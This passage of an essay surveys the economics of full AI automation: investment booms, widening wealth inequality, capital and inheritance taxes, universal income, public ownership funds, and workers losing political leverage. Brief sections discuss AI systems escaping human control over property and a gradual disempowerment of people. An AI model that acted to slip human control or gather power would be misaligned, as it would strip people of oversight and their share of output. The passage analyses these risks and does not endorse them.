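Edhan and Hellman assume that owners save fixed fractions of their income and that these savings are available for automation. They therefore show when owners could afford to continue without workers, but not that owners would find enough worth building. An economy could pass breakaway and still have the demand problem Kalecki described.

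### Whether an AI boom could finance itself

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) assumes that saving depends on wealth. Workers in his model spend all their wages. Owners value wealth itself as well as consumption, which is one answer to Luxemburg's question about what investment is for. As they get richer, they want to save more, and they accept a lower return on their capital. By his formula, owners who initially require a 4% return might accept 2% once they are six times as rich.

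The return on capital normally falls as firms add more of it, so investment eventually stops. While firms are deploying AI, though, added AI capital acts as extra labour for the ordinary machines, so the return stays steady. Once owners are rich enough to accept that return, investment continues until AI runs into limits such as a shortage of data or electricity. The economy can therefore settle in either of two stable states, one with little capital and one with much more.

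The economy moves from the low state to the high one only if investors overestimate returns for a while. Their optimism raises share prices, which encourages firms to build. If firms build enough capital to pass a threshold before investors notice their mistake, share prices fall but the new capital is still worth maintaining. If investors notice too soon, prices crash and the economy drifts back to the low state. For example, if investors at first overestimate the annual return by 4 percentage points, then at one learning speed their error falls to 2 points after four years and to 1 point after another eight. Firms have to pass the threshold before the remaining optimism is too weak to support share prices.

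Caballero does not fit the model to data, so it cannot show whether the present boom will last long enough. Wages in the model grow while firms add only ordinary machines, stay flat while firms deploy AI, and grow again once firms have deployed as much AI as they can. Without a limit on how much AI firms can deploy, wages would stay flat from the start of deployment, however much capital firms added.

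People who expect powerful AI could also save more before it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that believe the rich will control more of the future AI labour, so each saves to get ahead of the others. Because they all save more, none gains on the others, and they all consume less in the meantime. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Such households would supply plenty of capital for machines but would buy less of everything else.

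### A slump on the way to a stable economy

Caballero opens with Keynes's remark that the investments of 1925 to 1929 had enormously enriched the world, even though some were unwise. Keynes wrote this in 1931, when millions of people had lost their jobs in the Depression. Caballero's model has no unemployment. He concludes that wages never fall below their starting level even if the boom fails, but we can learn little from this about workers in a real crash, who could lose their jobs.

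Automation could cause a slump even if the economy it leads to is stable. Suppose output is 100, workers earn and spend 60, and owners spend the other 40. AI then cuts wages from 60% of output to 40%. If owners immediately raised their spending to 60, output would stay at 100 and workers would receive 40. If they raise it only to 50, output falls to about 83 and workers receive 33. Workers then lose income both because machines take over their tasks and because firms sell less. Some may stop paying their mortgages, and the banks' losses could make the slump worse.

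Governments can fight this kind of slump by cutting interest rates, spending more or giving people money, and Heteconomist suggests creating public jobs outside the market. In the 1960s, stronger demand also brought Americans back to work, because firms needed more workers to increase output. Under full automation, firms could meet the extra demand with machines, so a government could restore sales and profits without restoring wages.

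The economy could then stabilise with owners as its main customers. Supermarkets and makers of cheap cars would shrink, while firms that built data centres or yachts would grow. Owners could still make a profit if they left unwanted capacity idle. Their firms would not need to feed people who had lost their wages, even if they had the machines to do it.

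## Ownership, power and whether the system would still be capitalism

If firms can sell their output without paying wages, people have to live on what they own or on what owners and governments give them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel predict that ownership will then become more and more concentrated unless governments redistribute it.

Trammell and Patel's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that the gap between the rich and everyone else widens because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortune. Trammell and Patel think this describes history poorly, because accumulation used to correct itself. They compare it to a desert where a few people own all the wells. If the owners keep digging, the price of water falls faster than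 the quantity grows, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it. Machines lost value in the same way when there were too few workers to use them, and wages rose. Machines that can replace workers stay useful however many there are, so this correction stops.

### How fortunes grow apart

Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital, which earns 10% a year no matter how much capital the economy has. One family saves 80% of its income and the other saves 40%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year.

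| | At the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty family's wealth | $1 million | $46.9 million | $2,200 million |
| Free-spending family's wealth | $1 million | $7.1 million | $50.5 million |
| Thrifty family's share of the total | 50% | 87% | 98% |

The free-spending family still becomes fifty times as rich, and for the first 29 years it consumes more than the thrifty one. But a family with no capital and a wage of $50,000 still earns $50,000 after a century if extra machines no longer raise wages.

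Unequal returns have the same effect as unequal saving. If the free-spending family also saved 80% but earned only 5%, its fortune would still grow by 4% a year. Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to keep earning higher returns, partly because they can invest in fast-growing companies that don't yet sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

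Unequal access to credit could also keep workers and capitalists in separate classes, even if they were equally thrifty. Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens (2023), whose work Edhan and Hellman cite, study how unequal access to finance affects the distribution of income as automation nears completion. If anyone could borrow at 5% to buy machines that earn 10%, a worker could borrow $1 million and keep $50,000 a year after interest. But lenders want security. Owners can offer the machines they already have, while a worker whose job is about to disappear cannot even offer future wages.

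Automation can increase inequality long before it is complete. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* that it does so by raising the return on wealth, which also makes stagnant wages more likely.

American wealth is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Of the public shares that households hold, the richest 1% own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. About half of what the poorest half own is real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. If capital earned all income, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95. The highest national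 figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They also expect people and countries to lose their main ways of catching up. Today, founders who start with an idea often make new fortunes, but if AI systems become the entrepreneurs, the profits would go to whoever owns the systems. A family that spends its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries have grown quickly by giving underused workers modern equipment, but having those workers is no advantage when machines don't need them. Oil and minerals would help some of these countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them.

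### Whether capital would keep growing

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but doubts that the share would approach 100%. One reason he gives is that the elasticities measured in the past are low. Another is that owners add machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and a reward for waiting. If machines lose 5% of their value each year to wear and 25% because better ones come out, and savers want 3%, a machine has to earn 33% of its price every year. If returns ever drop below that, owners stop accumulating machines, perhaps when they receive 70% or 80% of income.

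Albrecht is right that a rising share need not reach 100%, but obsolescence is a weak reason to expect it to stop. Machines become obsolete because the same performance gets cheaper. Suppose a $10,000 machine has to earn $3,300 a year. If an equally good one costs $7,500 a year later, it has to earn only $2,475. The required return is still 33%, but the dollar amount falls as machines get cheaper, so firms can keep adding capacity. Scarce land or energy is a more plausible limit. Even if accumulation stopped when the share reached 80%, people without capital would have to split the remaining 20%.

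### Whether owners would keep their property

Other critics doubt that today's owners, or their heirs, would keep what they have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), agrees that extreme inequality follows from the premises, but objects that several of them are unstated: that people remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and have legal claims that somebody will enforce at any scale. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting legal ownership against a superintelligent AI to waving a crayoned card at the sea. Ben Thompson also finds it odd to expect such powerful AI to remain subject to human control and the property laws of 2025.

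People could also lose ownership without any theft. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit cites *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* for the argument that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems can judge but ordinary investors cannot. Legal owners might also give up control willingly. Suppose a billionaire leaves her fortune to a foundation run by an AI system and required to reinvest everything. At a 10% return, it outgrows even the thrifty family, and no person ever receives any of the income, although the AI does exactly what she asked. American foundations have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times that rate.

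These objections make it much less certain that the heirs of today's rich would end up owning almost everything, but they give no reason to think that people without property would do better.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, with higher rates on larger fortunes. If everyone's returns were taxed at 50%, the two families' fortunes would grow by 4% and 2%, so the gap between them would still widen. If only the thrifty family's returns were taxed at 50%, both fortunes would grow by 4%.

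Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital income. Suppose savers won't accept a return below 4% after tax. With a 50% tax, they will finance only machines that earn at least 8%. Firms then use fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. In a model where savers are this inflexible, wages eventually fall by more than the tax brings in, so the government could not fully compensate workers even by giving them all the revenue.

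This is a serious objection while firms still need workers, though savers may be less sensitive to returns than the model assumes. It does not apply to the economy in Trammell and Patel's forecast. If machines earn 10% no matter how many there are, owners cannot push the return up by investing less, so they bear the tax themselves. The tax slows growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

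Owners could also move their capital abroad. At a 5% return, an investor who makes all new investments in a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100%, it takes less than a year. Robot factories also would not need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax needs international agreement, but they admit it would be hard to enforce, because a country that refused to join could outgrow all the others combined.

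Other taxes avoid some of these problems. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, does not discourage saving, but the same people would still own the machines. Land cannot be moved abroad to escape a tax, but a tax on natural resources can raise at most the 5% or so of income that they earn. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances in particular. They argue that this should discourage saving less, because about half of what people leave is money they had meant to spend on themselves. Mowshowitz replies that the rich may stop dying once AI has cured ageing. Requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount would slow their accumulation of wealth, but it would also reward waste, and officials would have to decide what counts as spending.

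### Paying everyone an income

A universal income gives every person a regular payment whether or not they work. It replaces the wage as a claim on output without changing who owns capital. How much a given tax rate can pay depends on how productive the machines are. A tax of 5% of output pays each person $4,000 a year if output per person is $80,000, and $40,000 if automation multiplies output by ten.

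In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that a country that taxes its AI companies to pay such an income could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two economies of equal size each invest half their output and grow by 20% a year. If one cuts its investment by a tenth to fund the payments, its growth falls to about 18%, and after fifty years the other is 2.3 times as large. The gap disappears if the government can fund the payments by making owners consume less instead of by cutting investment.

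The other weakness is that recipients depend on each year's budget. A wage earner can look for another employer, but someone living on a universal income has only one payer.

### Owning a share of the machines

The British economist James Meade faced the same choice in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He imagined automation cutting wages' share of income until a few immensely rich owners employed everyone else as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids, and called this a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". He argued that if unions or minimum wages kept pay up, firms would hire fewer people, and that a welfare state would need taxes high enough to weaken incentives. He was more interested in changing who owned property, by spreading private wealth more widely or by having the state own part of the country's capital and pay everyone an equal "social dividend".

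If capital earns 90 out of an output of 100, a 30% tax on capital income and a public fund that owns 30% of every firm each bring in 27. The fund also gets votes at shareholders' meetings, and its income grows with profits without a new tax law. But the state first has to buy the shares with taxes or borrowed money, or take them, and a later government can sell them.

Norway has the best-known fund, built from oil revenue. Drago and Laine put it at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. At a 3% return after inflation, it would pay each person about $9,000 a year, which is useful but not enough to live on there. Automation might raise the return. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, so other countries may struggle to copy it.

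Australia spreads ownership through private pension funds. According to Noema's *Wages Vs. Wealth In The Coming AI Boom*, 15 million Australians belonged to funds holding $2.3 trillion in 2023, more than the country's annual output. Employers pay into these funds in proportion to wages, so the scheme can turn workers into shareholders, but a young person who never finds a job would get nothing from it.

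The state could also own the computers that run AI and give each citizen a share of the compute to use or rent out. In an economy like Restrepo's, where nearly all income goes to compute, this would give each citizen a share of nearly all income. Such a fund would need constant reinvestment. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year, so a fund that paid out all its rent would have about a sixth of its original value after five years. State ownership would also give the government control of the machines that everyone depended on.

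### Weakening intellectual property

Mason would weaken copyrights and patents so that owners earn less in the first place. If anyone could copy a leading AI model, its developer could no longer charge much more than the cost of running it, and prices would fall for everyone. This would work best against profits that come from software alone. Data centres, power stations and land would still belong to the same people, and much of the income could move to them. Companies might also spend less on developing models if rivals could copy them at once. Lower prices would not be enough for people with no income, who could not buy even very cheap food.

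### When nobody needs workers

All these remedies need a government willing to act against the interests of the richest owners. Workers have had some power to insist on this, because they can strike, governments need their taxes, and armies need soldiers. Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove all three kinds of leverage. Governments build schools partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and firms offer good pay because staff can leave. If AI systems do the work, neither governments nor firms have an economic reason to spend money on people.

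Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would see it as a warning sign if rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil.

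But governments with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and the same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a state with AI surveillance and armed drones.

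Drago and Laine also draw on the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and Drago and Laine report that power and wealth became less concentrated. An army of machines could reverse that change.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from workers to everyone. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without them. Even brutal governments have had to keep enough people fed and cooperative to function. If AI does the work, the administration and the policing, that need disappears. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and ministries that keep people in charge may lose to those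 that do not. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion. The economist Joseph Stiglitz likewise fears that AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but lose influence over what the economy produces, as the free-spending family does when its share of wealth shrinks to 2%. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems and their owners outbid them.

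### Whether people would keep political power

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that only useful people get support. Most no longer work, and they could not hold a successful strike, yet rich democracies pay them large pensions because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. But workers still fund those pensions, and states still rely on soldiers and officials who have parents of their own. No democracy has yet tried to support its citizens without needing any of them as workers, soldiers or officials.

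Research on the resource curse also offers some hope for established democracies. Drago and Laine cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that AI revenue would be most dangerous where institutions are already weak.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as an incentive to work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. They also argue that people may have political power because they can cause destruction, as well as because they are needed in production, and that more people may gain this ability as technology spreads. They compare deliberately preserving shared power to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit.

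Kulveit answers in the comments that engineered diseases, one of their examples, kill people but do not harm data centres. A state that feared such attacks would also have a reason to watch or confine its population. This is convincing, because a threat that works mainly against other citizens is a poor replacement for a strike, which hurts the employer.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress even as economic and political systems erode. Chip factories need stable supply chains, power grids and enforceable contracts. But governments can maintain power grids while neglecting schools and pensions, so much of what people depend on could decay without slowing AI.

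Drago and Laine would try to keep people economically useful by developing technologies that help them compete with existing elites. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour permanently scarce is hopeless, because higher wages make it more profitable to build machines that replace workers. If they are right, the best time to create a public fund or a guaranteed income is while workers can still strike. A later government could still abolish either one, but it would have to take away something people already owned or expected.

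### Which outcomes would still be capitalism

Four arrangements could follow once wages no longer support most people. The table shows whether each would count as capitalism under two definitions. The first requires only private property, markets and production for profit. The second also requires widespread wage labour.

| Arrangement | What people without large fortunes live on | Private property and markets | Widespread wage labour as well |
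|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism with few workers | Public payments and a few wages | Capitalist | Not capitalist |
| Rentier or feudal order | Gifts from owners, or pay for serving them | Capitalist while owners trade freely | Capitalist only if many people work as paid servants |
| Citizens as shareholders | Dividends | Capitalist | Not capitalist |
| Common ownership | Equal payments from public firms | Not capitalist | Not capitalist |

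In a capitalism with few workers, private firms compete and invest much as they do now, and taxes support the people those firms do not employ. The two definitions give different answers about whether this is still capitalism, even when the facts are the same. Under a third definition, from Logic magazine, the core of capitalism is accumulation and people's dependence on markets for what they need. Accumulation would continue, and people would still buy their food, but they would no longer get the money by selling labour power.

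A rentier order differs from this mainly in politics, because owners decide what everyone else receives. If they hire enough servants, as in Meade's nightmare, the system counts as capitalist even under the stricter definition, although profits would no longer come from the servants' work. Calling it feudal fits the inherited rank but overstates the security of the people at the bottom, because Engels's serf held a piece of land and people whom nobody needed would not.

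The rentier order would also stop being capitalist under both definitions if ownership became concentrated enough. Trammell and Patel note that when large fortunes earn the highest returns, it is most efficient for a few people to hold everything. A single owner would not need markets or prices, as with Steedman's three industries.

If citizens were shareholders, many might still take jobs, but they would no longer meet Marx's second condition for the wage relation, that workers have nothing to sell but their labour. A person with $40,000 a year in dividends could refuse a bad employer. By the stricter definition, capitalism would therefore end when people gained a real alternative to wages, even if millions still chose to work. A generous universal income would have the same effect.

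Private property could outlast wage labour, but a system of common ownership would not be capitalist under either definition, because private owners would no longer hold the capital. It could still use markets rather than central planning. Trammell and Patel describe a state that owns all the capital while AI entrepreneurs run competing firms, experiment with products and respond to prices. Citizens would receive cash and decide what to buy.

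All four arrangements allow a decent life, but none guarantees it. Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, lists three common criticisms of capitalism: that it distributes wealth unjustly, that owners exploit workers by taking surplus value, and that people without property have to work for those who have it. Full automation would remove the grounds for the second and third, because owners would not want anyone's labour. The first would become stronger if Trammell and Patel are right about inequality. People without property would no longer have bosses, but they would also have nothing to offer in exchange for what they need.
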